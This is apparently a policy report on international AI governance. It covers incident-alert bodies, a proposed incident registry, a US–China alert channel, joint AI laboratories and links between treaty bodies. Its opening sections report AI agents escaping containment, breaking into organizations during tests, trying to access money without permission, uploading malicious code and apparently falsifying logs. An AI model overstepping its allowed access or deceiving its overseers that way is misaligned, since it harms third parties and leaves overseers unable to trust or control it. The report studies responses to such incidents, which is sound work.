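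A rule like the one WHO used on 1 January 2020 could have saved several days. If Hugging Face had reported the attack to an emergency body on 14 July, and the body had asked every large developer to check its running agents within 24 hours, OpenAI might have recognized its agents on 15 July instead of 20 July, unless the falsified logs had misled it. The body could have done this with a duty officer, a list of contacts at perhaps twenty companies and a promise from those companies to answer. It would not have needed inspectors or the power to punish anyone.

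Every country that is party to the International Health Regulations must keep an office that WHO can reach at any hour. Since 2024, more than a hundred governments have joined a similar UN directory of contact points for serious cyber incidents. Governments could extend the directory to AI fairly cheaply, but it is voluntary and doesn't oblige members to call or help one another.

An emergency body for AI would need a different design from one for epidemics because developers can often shut down their own agents, which no one can do with a virus. Finding the right company quickly is therefore more important than making a formal declaration, and a committee that takes two days to meet would be of little use during a three-day attack. Developers couldn't shut down the agents, however, if criminals had copied the model onto their own machines. The emergency body would then have to warn everyone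 at risk and help them protect themselves, as health agencies do, by supplying software fixes, experts and computing power.

Governments and AI companies have similar incentives to stay silent. After South Africa promptly reported the Omicron variant in November 2021, other countries banned flights from southern Africa within days. A company that reports an escaped agent can expect lawsuits, investigations and nervous customers. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organizations during tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* describes an escape that summer in which a model tried to access money without permission and uploaded malicious code to a software repository. Anyone who downloads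 from such a repository has good reason to want a warning within hours, even if lawyers take months to settle who is to blame. This is one more reason to let companies report in confidence, as American pilots can.

### The scientists' proposal for a registry

On 13 October 2026, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, published an open letter asking for an international body to deal with such escapes. According to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, the body would oversee containment standards for models that can carry out cyberattacks. It would also keep a registry of significant security incidents, which should eventually become public. Until stronger oversight exists, the scientists want developers to keep frontier models on machines not connected to outside networks.

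In September 2024, another group of scientists had already suggested that each country create an authority to respond to AI incidents within its borders, with an international body to follow in the long term, according to Fortune (2024). By the time of the 2026 letter, actual break-ins had occurred. BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* reports that David Lie, a University of Toronto computer scientist who signed the letter, said the group began drafting it because models were "breaking containment during testing".

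The proposal would mostly help with prevention and review. If Anthropic had registered its April incidents soon after they happened, OpenAI's staff could have checked before July whether their own tests had the same weaknesses. This assumes that Anthropic had noticed the incidents in time, which a registry cannot guarantee. To warn a hospital in the middle of the night, the body would also need staff on duty and the right to pass on urgent information. Published accounts of the letter mention neither.

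The number of incidents the registry would contain is also uncertain. BetaKit describes a duty to report every security incident that involves a containment failure, while CNA refers to significant incidents. A broad rule would include harmless escapes that reveal a weakness before anyone gets hurt, but it could make the serious cases harder to notice. The body could accept short reports of all escapes and require a full investigation only when an agent reaches somebody else's system.

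Yann LeCun, who shared the same Turing Award, did not sign the letter. CNA reports that he attributes the recent incidents mainly to engineering failures rather than existential danger from AI. The signatories partly agree, and blame some of the incidents on "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices", according to the letter as quoted in *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*. LeCun's explanation is a weak objection to a registry. Aviation authorities collect reports of ordinary engineering failures because other airlines may fly the same aircraft.

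The European Union's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, doubted the need for new rules for a different reason. Four days before the letter appeared, she told Reuters that the AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems. The Act gives the Commission a way to learn about incidents, at least when a company sells its models in Europe. But the Commission has no duty to warn Kenya or Brazil about what it learns, and those countries cannot compel an American company to tell them directly.

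Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, has floated a broader international body, a "technology stability board" that would regulate testing, evaluation and release and include a way to report incidents, according to BetaKit. The name resembles Bremmer and Suleyman's Geotechnology Stability Board. If Solomon's board also decided which models a company may release, companies would have a reason to hide their accidents from it.

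Any such body would also depend on the laboratories' home governments. CNA reports that the Trump administration had blocked American companies from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to their models and lifted the block only two days before the letter came out. One government's decision was enough to stop outside experts from looking for dangerous abilities before a model's release, when detecting them takes the fewest resources.

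### The US–China incident channel

The only new international arrangement for AI emergencies in 2026 is between the United States and China. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed the system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September and kept chip export controls out of the discussion. The two countries held their first AI dialogue during the same meetings, which were part of their regular trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Within a week, both governments announced they would create a communication channel for AI incidents and continue the dialogue.

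The U.S. and Chinese statements are nearly identical except for the name of the technology. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House on "SI incidents", short for Trump's preferred term "super intelligence", and the Chinese government on "AI incidents". The difference is probably only political, but if an official in Washington took "super intelligence" literally, hardly any current incident would count as an SI incident.

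Progress since then has been slow. On 10 November Bessent still described the channel as one the two countries were establishing. He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). A week later, no public statement had explained what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

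Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this promise. The two governments scheduled their next AI dialogue for 27 November, according to the Taiwanese news report *中美人工智慧對話 登場* from UDN. There is no known account of that dialogue and no known use of the channel.

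Experts who spoke to VOA disagreed about what should trigger an alert. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested one whenever an autonomous agent gains unauthorized access to websites or other online systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. The Hugging Face attack would have met Triolo's test but probably not Chan's. Triolo's broader trigger seems better for a new channel because officials could practise on minor cases before a major one, but it could also produce so many alerts that each side starts to ignore them.

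Triolo also pointed out that each government first needs rules requiring its own companies to report. Otherwise the US government might learn of an escape from the newspapers, as it could have in July, and have nothing to pass on for days. Each handover, from company to ministry to foreign ministry, also adds delay and another chance of failure.

Political tension could close the channel when the two countries need it most. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A channel for technical staff might survive such a quarrel more easily than one for ministers, particularly if both sides test it every week. However, Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that both leaders should quickly learn of an incident affecting nuclear command systems, so technical staff would need a fast way to alert them.

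If an American company's AI agents shut down a hospital in Indonesia, nothing the US and Chinese governments have published would require either of them to tell the Indonesian government. They could agree to forward any alert that concerns a third country, using the UN's directory of cyber contacts, without giving other states a say in how the channel between them works.

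## Joint development and shared access

Assessors, standard-setters, inspectors and emergency staff all deal with AI that others have built. Several plans would also have governments build frontier AI together, study its safety together, or supply it to countries that cannot build their own. Building, studying and supplying AI require different resources, but people often discuss them as one project, a "CERN for AI", after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) identifies five concepts behind the phrase. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen used it in February 2025 for a plan to build huge data centres. A spokeswoman later said the reference to CERN was symbolic and implied no role for Switzerland, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland risks exclusion from Europe's 'CERN for AI'*.

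### What each task requires

| | Joint development | Joint safety research | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main inputs | Billions of dollars a year, many chips in a few places, experienced engineers | Safety researchers, some computing power, permission to study companies' models | Money to buy or subsidize AI services, local data, training, electricity |
| Natural decision-makers | The states that pay for the project and host it | Scientists, within a budget that funders set | Donors and receiving countries together |
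| Output | A powerful model | Published tests and safety methods | Services that clinics, schools and farms can use |
| Main security risk | Someone steals the model | A researcher leaks a company's secrets | A user misuses or imitates the model |

Ho and colleagues propose an AI Safety Project that would do only safety research. It would have its own engineers and large computers, but it would study models that companies had built. Companies have good reason to refuse access, because a visiting researcher could copy a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or learn how to build a similar one. Ho and colleagues suggest matching the level of access to the research. Researchers who test for dangerous abilities can often use a model online without receiving a copy. Those who study a model's inner workings need the weights, but an older and less sensitive model may be enough.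 The Project would publish its safety findings and could license commercially valuable inventions cheaply to its members.

The Frontier AI Collaborative would mainly handle access to AI. Ho and colleagues say companies may serve some countries badly because their models don't suit local languages and conditions, their prices are too high, or they don't give local developers enough access to adapt a model. The Collaborative could respond without training a frontier model itself, by buying access in bulk or paying a company to fill a gap, such as the poor medical translation into Tigrinya that the UN's scientific panel found.

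Ho and colleagues doubt that access alone would help much, because a clinic also needs a reliable internet connection, trained staff and someone to repair the system. They are unsure whether a Collaborative would be a better use of development money than other programmes.

### CERN, Intelsat and Gavi

Three existing or former organizations have had similar tasks. CERN runs shared physics experiments. Intelsat built and operated a global network of communications satellites. Gavi helps poorer countries pay for immunization and also bought vaccines for COVAX.

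| | CERN | Intelsat | Gavi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Member states, 25 of them in 2025 | Members, in proportion to their investment | A Swiss foundation without shareholders |
| Votes | One per state | By use of the system: just over 60% for the United States in 1964, at most 40% from 1973 | One per board member, with five seats each for donor and developing-country governments |
| Money | About 1.2 billion Swiss francs a year from members | Members' capital and usage charges; the American member raised $200 million by selling shares | More than $9 billion in pledges for 2026–30 |
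| Results | Published | Members used all inventions free and earned returns on their capital | Manufacturers keep their patents, and countries get cheaper vaccines |
| Closest AI task | Safety research | Joint development | Access |

CERN's founding convention rules out military work and requires it to publish its results. Members can easily accept these terms in particle physics, where a discovery rarely gives one of them an advantage over another. Publication would also suit a new method for detecting deception in a model, but it would be reckless for the weights of a model that can attack power stations.

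CNA's *CERN and Mistral partner to build Flare* reports that CERN agreed in October 2026 to develop a physics model called Flare with the French company Mistral. CERN has the data from its experiments, Mistral knows how to train large models, and they intend to share the result with other physicists.

Intelsat is a better precedent for a valuable technology that one country dominates. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the United States brought in European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia, though it could have built the satellite network alone. An American company, COMSAT, managed the network and hired other companies to build the satellites.

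The voting rules gave the allies limited influence. On important decisions the United States needed another 12.5% of the votes. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% between them, so at least some Europeans had to agree. If a dispute over the budget, contracts or launches lasted 60 days, the requirement fell to 8.5%. The Europeans could therefore delay these decisions but not block them.

The 1964 agreement was also temporary. The Americans accepted that they would lose some control in a later negotiation in return for a quick start on favourable terms. Intelsat covered every continent by 1969, although competition later weakened it and its members privatized it in 2001. Forethought warns that the United States may not accept the same deal for AI if it expects its lead to grow. Early decisions about AI may also be harder to reverse than the choice of a satellite. And copying a model's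 weights gives a thief the finished product, while a satellite's blueprints would not give them a telephone service.

Donors can secure access to a technology without owning it, as Gavi's donors did with pneumonia vaccines. In 2009 they offered $1.5 billion to manufacturers that would supply the vaccines to poorer countries. Manufacturers received $7 a dose for part of their early supply and in return promised further doses for at most $3.50. Donors could similarly promise to pay for medical translation into Tigrinya once a company's model passed an accuracy test. The company would keep ownership of its model, and donors would pay nothing if the model failed the test.

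### One laboratory for the world

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose the most centralized form of joint development. Their consortium would be the only organization in the world allowed to build advanced AI. Member states would forbid everyone else to train a model using more than a set amount of computation. The paper suggests a limit of 10²⁴ calculations, which a few hundred advanced chips could perform. Cloud companies would enforce the limit first, since they already record how much computing their customers use. Members would later have to track chips and restrict their export.

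The laboratory would keep its computers off the internet, divide its scientists into separate teams and threaten leakers with prison. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a neutral site such as Singapore. The scientists would first try to match the abilities of existing models using designs they could prove safe. They would build something more capable only if that worked, and otherwise stop and wait for a breakthrough. Members would benefit first from scientific discoveries, such as new medicines, made with systems built for narrow tasks.

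Every country could join the ban and share the benefits, while only selected scientists would see the most sensitive research. *Taking control* (2023), a companion paper, presents the consortium as a way to put dangerous AI under democratic oversight. How democratic it would be depends on who votes, but Hausenloy and colleagues don't propose a voting rule. They also leave aside whether such a ban is politically possible.

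*A Narrow Path*, which Miotti also co-wrote, keeps the joint laboratory but puts a separate commission in charge of the computing limits. In an online discussion of the proposal, one reader suggested that the laboratory sell shares and subscriptions to win over the AI industry.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a plan based on a similar idea. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The nine founding countries would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would pay one or more existing companies to build AGI and ban frontier training outside the project.

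The United States would hold 52% of the equity, and the other eight founders would share 15%. States that stay outside but stop training frontier models would receive 10%, and the project would sell the remaining 23% to other countries and companies. The United States could decide most matters alone, but releasing a model would require a two-thirds majority and the consent of six founders. If votes followed equity exactly, the nine founders would together have 67% of the votes, just over two-thirds.

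### Keeping the developer apart from its judges

A joint laboratory such as MAGIC would have reasons to approve its own models, because scientists who had spent years on a design would also be assessing the proof that it was safe. It would also have an interest in the rules for everyone else. If it recommended a lower computing limit, outsiders would find it hard to tell whether it was responding sensibly to better training methods or protecting its monopoly. Hausenloy and colleagues do allow for a monitoring agency and say that a separate auditing body could complement MAGIC.

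In Forethought's plan, the conflict of interest involves governments as well as scientists, because the governments voting on whether to release a model would also earn money from it. The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI*, a 2025 blueprint for a European laboratory, proposes two independent expert boards to check the work against the institution's goals. These boards may notice a problem early, but the member countries make the final decision, and they may be reluctant to shelve the result after spending tens of billions of euros.

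A regulator that doesn't build the technology it oversees can still fail if it knows too little about it. The US Federal Aviation Administration was legally separate from Boeing but depended on the company for technical judgement. It had delegated much of the safety work on the 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees and did not fully understand a new flight-control system. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people.

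An AI inspectorate could avoid this without training frontier models. Britain's AI Security Institute has learned a great deal by testing other organisations' models, though its main weakness is needing permission to see them. An inspectorate with a legal right of access, competitive salaries and a programme for borrowing researchers from laboratories could probably keep up. It would have to keep borrowed researchers away from their own employers' models.

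A monopoly would make it much harder to staff a separate inspectorate, since nobody outside the laboratory would have recent experience with frontier AI. MAGIC's scientists would also sign agreements not to work on similar projects after they left. The consortium would have to exempt work at the inspectorate from those agreements, or inspectors would soon know less than the people they were inspecting. With that exemption, the case for separation is strong, because governments can hire and train experts more easily than a laboratory can become impartial about its own work.

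### Access as a reward for accepting rules

Forethought would use access to persuade countries outside its project not to compete with it. A state that stopped training frontier models would be "in good standing" and would get cheap online access to the project's AI, the right to trade in AI products, a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty, and part of the 10% of equity. The project would divide half of that 10% equally among such states and the other half by population.

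Suppose 150 countries qualify and the project distributes $100 billion in profits, half in equal shares and half by population. A country with 2% of their combined population would receive about $33 million from the first half and $100 million from the second. A country that could never have trained a frontier model would give up nothing for this money, much as most members of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had no bomb programme to abandon. As with the Collaborative's offer, a state with its own AI industry would be harder to persuade.

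The form of access affects both security and enforcement. A supplier can cut off online access when a government breaks the rules, but cannot take back a copy of the model's weights. Online access is therefore the better reward. However, it gives local developers less freedom to adapt a model, which is one of the problems the Collaborative is supposed to solve. Cutting it off could also hurt patients whose hospitals rely on it. A milder penalty would leave existing services running and refuse new ones, as the United States did with Mexican airlines.

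How much countries want guaranteed access depends on what else they can get. In December 2026 von der Leyen complained that the United States and China had restricted access to leading technology over the past year, according to HotNews.ro's *„Urgența” situației cu care se confruntă europenii în fața SUA*. Such restrictions make guaranteed access more attractive. But some companies, including Mistral, publish the weights of powerful models for anyone to download. If a free model is good enough for a country's schools and clinics, its government has little reason to accept new rules in exchange for a better one.

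Ho and colleagues also see a danger in rewarding states with access to AI. A general-purpose model that helps one member protect its power stations may help another attack them. They suggest that the Collaborative might have to exclude states likely to use AI for non-peaceful purposes. The Collaborative should not make that judgement alone, because its success depends on reaching many countries and it would be tempted to overlook violations.

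### Speed, power and researchers

A joint project could bring dangerous AI sooner. Forethought wants its project to fund training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, and accepts that this would speed up development. It considers the tradeoff worthwhile because a project far ahead of its rivals could pause for several months at a critical point. Whether this argument holds depends on which countries stay outside the project. Forethought would invite China to join, but not as a founder, and if China refused, it might respond to a much larger Western project by accelerating its own.

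In theory, MAGIC answers the objection better because it bans competing work and starts with existing abilities. But Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that the consortium might discover how to get the same performance from smaller models. If that method leaked, others could apply it to the largest models and make them far more capable.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, would preserve access to current, safe AI. Countries could therefore share AI without jointly building a more powerful version.

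The concern about power is at least as serious, since whoever controlled the only AGI could dominate everyone else. Forethought lists this as one of its main hesitations about an international project. Its plan would put half the data centres outside the United States, give leaders of all the founding countries access to kill switches, and split the encrypted weights so that six founders would have to agree to unlock them. These measures would make an American takeover harder, but the weights have to be unlocked for the model to run, and the government hosting the data centre where it runs might seize them then. If any founder could use a kill switch alone, it could shut down services in other countries during an unrelated dispute.

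The main worry about the AI Safety Project is that it would take safety researchers away from the companies that need them. In the Hugging Face attack, for example, OpenAI's staff were best placed to stop the agents. Ho and colleagues suggest that researchers hold posts at both a company and the Project, and they expect the Project to attract people who would otherwise not work on AI safety. Hausenloy and colleagues add that a network of fewer than ten laboratories could replace a single site, which would let more researchers stay where they are but make secrets harder to protect.

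### Matching private money

Building frontier AI has become expensive. The Centre for Future Generations estimates that its proposed European laboratory would need €30–35 billion over three years, or about €11 billion a year. That is about 2% of the $725 billion or so that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend on data centres and other investments in 2026 (Tom's Hardware, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*).

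The Centre replies that the richest developer doesn't always win, and cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, which got strong results with relatively few resources. This is a good argument for funding new research but a weaker basis for a plan to stay at the frontier, because wealthier companies can copy a cheaper method and use it with many more chips. Forethought would avoid this competition by hiring the leading companies and banning frontier training elsewhere, but it expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade.

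Safety research and access need much less money. Gavi's pledges for 2026–30 come to about $1.8 billion a year, and a similar sum could pay for many translation services or a large programme of model testing.

Seven European countries have chosen a modest form of joint development. On 2 December 2026, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Finland and Luxembourg launched the European Future AI Initiative, a planned non-profit laboratory with resources worth more than €1 billion. Private partners have promised €800 million of this over five years, partly as computing time and engineering help, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI*. The governments are also considering 100 million hours of processor time a year, or about 11,400 chips running continuously. In early 2025, the Centre for Future Generations described private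 clusters under construction with more than 100,000 chips.

The laboratory plans to study models of the physical world, new learning methods and tools for scientific discovery, which Super Express' *Powstanie europejskie laboratorium AI* describes as going beyond today's large language models. A public consortium would own the laboratory and pool the countries' computing power, but the laboratory would choose the researchers and projects. The founders want open science but also new companies, and they have not yet set the terms for publishing results and models, according to Libnanews. Those terms will determine what outside universities and companies can use.

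## How specialized bodies can be linked

Scientists, standard-setters, inspectors and emergency staff can each do their jobs well and still fail as a group if a finding never reaches the people who should act on it. A plan to divide governance among specialized bodies therefore needs linkage mechanisms, which differ in what passes from one body to another.

| What passes | Example outside AI | Possible use for AI |
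|---|---|---|
| Information | Ozone scientists report to governments at least every four years | Developers' incident reports go to scientists as well as emergency staff |
| Rules | Trade law relies on another body's food standards | A trade agreement recognizes safety standards for frontier AI |
| Decisions | A committee refers countries that miss their ozone targets to all the treaty's members | A failed inspection leads to a meeting of governments |
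| People | Three chemicals treaties share a secretariat | Inspectors and standard-setters share lawyers and trainers |
| Money | A fund pays developing countries' costs of protecting ozone | Grants for computing power depend on following a standard |

### Science, decisions and money in the ozone treaties

The Vienna Convention of 1985 asks countries to cooperate on ozone research and monitoring but requires no cuts in pollution. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 added limits on the chemicals that destroy ozone. Both have 198 parties, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026).

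The Protocol puts duties on both scientists and governments. Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 6*, the parties must convene expert panels at least a year before each regular review of their controls, and the panels have a year to report. In 1997, when the parties changed the production rules for some of the oldest controlled chemicals, they cited these assessments as the basis for their decision, according to the University of Oregon's *Adjustments to Annex A of The Montreal Protocol* (1997). The scientists also have detailed deadlines, and a schedule from NOAA, the American ocean and atmosphere agency, set the end of January 2026 for second drafts, a week in July for the final review meeting and 31 December for delivery.

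The information link worked well in 2018, when scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11 were rising although the Protocol had banned its production. Monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan helped them trace much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen sharply.

A similar warning about HFC-23 has led to less. This gas, a by-product of making a common refrigerant, warms the climate about 14,800 times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide. In November 2025 the panels told governments that emissions estimated from air samples were 9,600 to 13,300 tonnes higher than the total that had been reported or otherwise explained, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025). The gap is equivalent to roughly 140 to 200 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. The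 panels had found no new source large enough to explain it, and some delegates saw little point in asking them for another update. A duty to report doesn't help much if nobody has the missing information, and many regions still have no stations that could show where the gas comes from.

The Protocol also turns decisions into obligations unusually quickly. Countries must receive a proposal for tighter limits six months before the meeting that considers it. They try to reach consensus but can adopt the proposal by a two-thirds vote as a last resort, according to the treaty text published by Japan's economy ministry, METI. The decision then binds every party, normally six months after official notice, according to the University of Oregon's *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*. In September 2007 the parties brought forward the phase-out of HCFCs, an interim replacement for CFCs,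 by ten years. The change took effect the following May, and no parliament had to ratify it.

This procedure covers only chemicals already on the list. Adding a new group requires an amendment, which countries have to ratify. The parties adopted the Kigali Amendment on HFCs in October 2016, and 22 of them had not ratified it ten years later, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda*. An AI treaty could likewise let members revise a computing threshold or a test quickly but require ratification for a new kind of duty. Some states might refuse to join a treaty whose limits others can tighten against their will. As of July 2026, the ozone regime's members had never taken a vote, so none had been outvoted on a limit.

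Another link deals with countries that miss their targets. The Protocol's Implementation Committee examines their cases and recommends decisions to the full meeting of the parties. In November 2025 the meeting adopted all nine decisions the committee proposed (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2025). The parties also suspended North Korea's right to trade in HCFCs, the first such suspension for any country. But they could not agree on who should fill an Eastern European seat on the committee, and settled its membership only at an extraordinary meeting the following July.

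Funding made these obligations easier for developing countries to accept. China and India joined the Protocol only after its members agreed in 1990 to create the Multilateral Fund. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 10*, the fund pays the "agreed incremental costs" of compliance. If a new refrigerator production line costs $3 million and one that avoids the banned chemicals costs $5 million, the incremental cost is $2 million. According to the Multilateral Fund, seven developed and seven developing countries supervise the spending.

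The fund pays in instalments and can reduce them if a country exceeds its agreed limits. Developing countries also have some protection. If one cannot comply because the money is inadequate, it can notify the Secretariat, and the other parties then cannot start compliance proceedings until they have met to consider the problem.

However, the science does not determine the size of the fund. The technology panel estimated that developing countries would need $1.23–1.69 billion for 2027–2029, according to allAfrica. Donors had objected in July that the panel's scenarios were unrealistic and that the previous budget had far exceeded actual needs. In November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million, or 41–57% of the estimate, including $335 million left over from earlier budgets. KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026)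 puts the previous three-year total at $965 million. The unspent money lends some support to the donors' complaint, though slow projects can also leave money unspent in countries that still need it.

### Food standards in trade law

The Codex Alimentarius Commission, which two UN agencies set up in 1963, writes food standards such as the maximum amount of a pesticide that may remain on an apple. The standards are voluntary, but since 1995 countries have had a strong reason to follow them. The WTO's *Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures* requires members to base their food-safety rules on international standards where these exist, and presumes that a rule conforming to a Codex standard is legal. A country may be stricter if it has a scientific justification or has chosen a higher level of protection on the basis of a risk assessment.

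Suppose Codex allows 0.1 milligrams of a pesticide per kilogram of apples. A country that adopts this limit is fairly safe from a trade complaint, but one that allows only 0.01 milligrams may have to defend its scientific reasoning before a WTO panel. The WTO can therefore use the standard without hiring its own toxicologists, and Codex doesn't need any power to punish.

Information also flows from the WTO back to Codex. A WTO committee monitors which standards countries use and asks those that reject one to explain why. It can then invite Codex to re-examine the standard. If the evidence is insufficient, a country may adopt a provisional measure, but it must look for better evidence and review the measure within a reasonable time.

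The link gave Codex standards more influence but also made them more political. In July 1995, months after the trade agreement took effect, Codex members approved limits for several growth hormones in beef by 33 votes to 29. The European Union banned such beef and lost a WTO case over the ban in 1998, mainly because it had not based the ban on an adequate risk assessment. It kept the ban, and the United States imposed duties on about $117 million of European goods a year. In 2012 Codex approved limits for ractopamine, a drug that makes pigs leaner, by 69 votes to 67.

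Frontier AI would need a different version of this link. The food agreement restrains countries whose rules are too strict, but a country with weak rules or none doesn't violate it. With AI, the greater worry is that countries will weaken their rules to attract companies. A trade agreement could protect countries that apply an AI safety standard from complaints, but to put pressure on other countries, it would also need something like the import restrictions that Ho and colleagues suggest. Governments should also require more than a bare majority to adopt any standard with such consequences, because otherwise a company could lose its export markets by a two-vote margin.

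### One secretariat for three chemicals treaties

The Basel Convention of 1989 controls international shipments of hazardous waste. The Rotterdam Convention of 1998 requires exporters of certain dangerous chemicals to respect the importing country's decision on whether to accept them, and the Stockholm Convention of 2001 restricts pollutants that persist in the environment for years. One product can fall under all three, as the insecticide endosulfan does. Stockholm's members agreed in 2011 to phase it out, Rotterdam's rules apply to trade in it, and Basel's apply when a farmer's unused stock crosses a border for disposal.

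The treaties originally had separate secretariats. In February 2010 their members met in Bali at the same time and adopted matching decisions to share management and services. A single executive secretary took over in 2011, and staff soon worked in teams organized by task instead of by treaty. A team that trains customs officers can now cover waste, pesticides and industrial chemicals in one visit. Members also hold the treaties' main conferences back to back, so a small country can send one delegation.

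The merger was politically possible because each treaty kept its own members, conference and legal powers, so no group of governments had to accept orders from another. It also helped that many countries belonged to all three treaties and often sent the same officials.

But sharing staff did not change how governments make decisions under each treaty. Rotterdam's scientific committee has recommended controls on trade in chrysotile asbestos, but a few countries have been able to block them since 2006 because listing a chemical requires consensus. Under Stockholm, which has the same secretariat, members can add a chemical by a three-quarters vote if they cannot reach consensus.

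AI bodies could share translators, lawyers and training staff, but sharing inspectors with the standard-setter would bring back the conflict of interest that separate bodies are meant to avoid.

### A framework convention with protocols

Governments negotiated the chemicals treaties separately and had to link them afterward. A framework convention provides a common structure from the beginning, and each state can decide which detailed protocols to join under it. Governments took this approach to ozone with the Vienna Convention, and Cass-Beggs and colleagues propose it for AI.

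The convention proposed by Cass-Beggs and colleagues would create a regular conference of all its members, with common procedures for reviewing progress and resolving disputes. Protocols could cover subjects such as access to AI, sharing the income from it, military uses, and overly persuasive AI. To get agreement quickly, they would leave the protocols to create most new institutions. But a body created under one protocol could also serve others. For example, the safety protocol's scientific commission might advise the members of a military protocol, so those members would not need to set up their own panel and negotiate its links to everyone else.

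States might sign the framework convention but never join a protocol under it. Ozone negotiators took only 30 months to get from the Vienna Convention to the Montreal Protocol. Progress on climate was slower. Governments adopted the UN climate convention in 1992 and its Kyoto Protocol in 1997, but the protocol took effect only in 2005, and the United States never ratified it. An AI convention could reduce this risk by opening for signature with its first protocol attached, or by setting a date for the conference to vote on one. Neither step would force a reluctant state to join the protocol, but a state that stayed out would still be part of the conference and receive the scientific reports.

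### How many links, and how often they work

Linking five bodies directly to one another would take 10 agreements, one for each pair. A coordinating hub would reduce this to 5, one for each body. The difference grows with the number of bodies, and eight would need 28 agreements without a hub but only 8 with one. However, the hub would be an additional organization to pay for, and every message between two bodies would have to pass through it, so all the links would fail at once if it failed. Some pairs also have little to tell each other and may not need a link. A sensible design would send routine business through the hub and keep direct links for anything urgent.

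The number of steps in a chain also affects its reliability. Suppose four independent bodies must act in sequence, and each acts in time with probability 0.9. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for AI bodies. The whole chain succeeds with probability 0.9⁴, or about 66%. If a second, fully independent chain does the same job, both fail with probability 0.34 × 0.34, or about 12%, so at least one succeeds about 88% of the time.

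Real chains are rarely so independent. Two scientific panels may share a chair or depend on the same company for evidence, and one powerful government may be able to block both chains. If each chain succeeds 66% of the time overall, but there is a 15% chance of a crisis that stops both, adding the second chain raises the chance of success to only about 81%. With a 30% chance of such a crisis, the figure is about 70%, which is hardly better than a single chain.

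Making each step more reliable can therefore be a better use of resources than building a second chain. If each of the four bodies acted in time with probability 0.97, one chain would succeed about 89% of the time. Removing a step also helps, since a chain of three steps, each with probability 0.9, would succeed about 73% of the time.

### From a finding to an emergency meeting

The plan by Cass-Beggs and colleagues sets no deadlines for passing work between its bodies and no defaults for when a body misses a deadline. The hypothetical example below adds both and assigns standards, inspections and emergencies to separate bodies.

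Suppose an international standard allows a company to release a model that cannot take over a simulated power station within four hours. On 1 March the scientific body learns that several approved models succeed when testers let them run for three days. Two national testing institutes confirm the result by 8 March.

| Handover | Document | Deadline | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists to standard-setter and emergency body | Two-page finding with a proposed three-day test, plus a confidential annex on the attack | 9 March, 24 hours after confirmation | The scientific body's secretariat sends the finding without its chairs' approval |
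| Standard-setter to verification body | Revised standard and a checklist for inspectors | 7 May, 60 days after confirmation | The proposed test applies for one year |
| Verification body to emergency body | Inspection report on each model in use | 6 June, or within 24 hours if a model fails | Other governments may treat a model without a report as unsafe |
| Emergency body to governments | Alert and a list of possible measures | Meeting within 48 hours of a failure report | The emergency body sends power companies its recommended precautions |

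The emergency body receives the finding on 9 March and can immediately tell power companies to disconnect vulnerable equipment, without waiting for a new standard to be negotiated.

During the negotiation, several companies say three days of testing is too expensive, and their governments want to limit it to one. On 7 May the standard-setter still has no agreement, so the scientists' test applies provisionally. This gives governments that dislike the test a reason to finish negotiating. The provisional test resembles the WTO's provisional food measures, except that it has a fixed end date.

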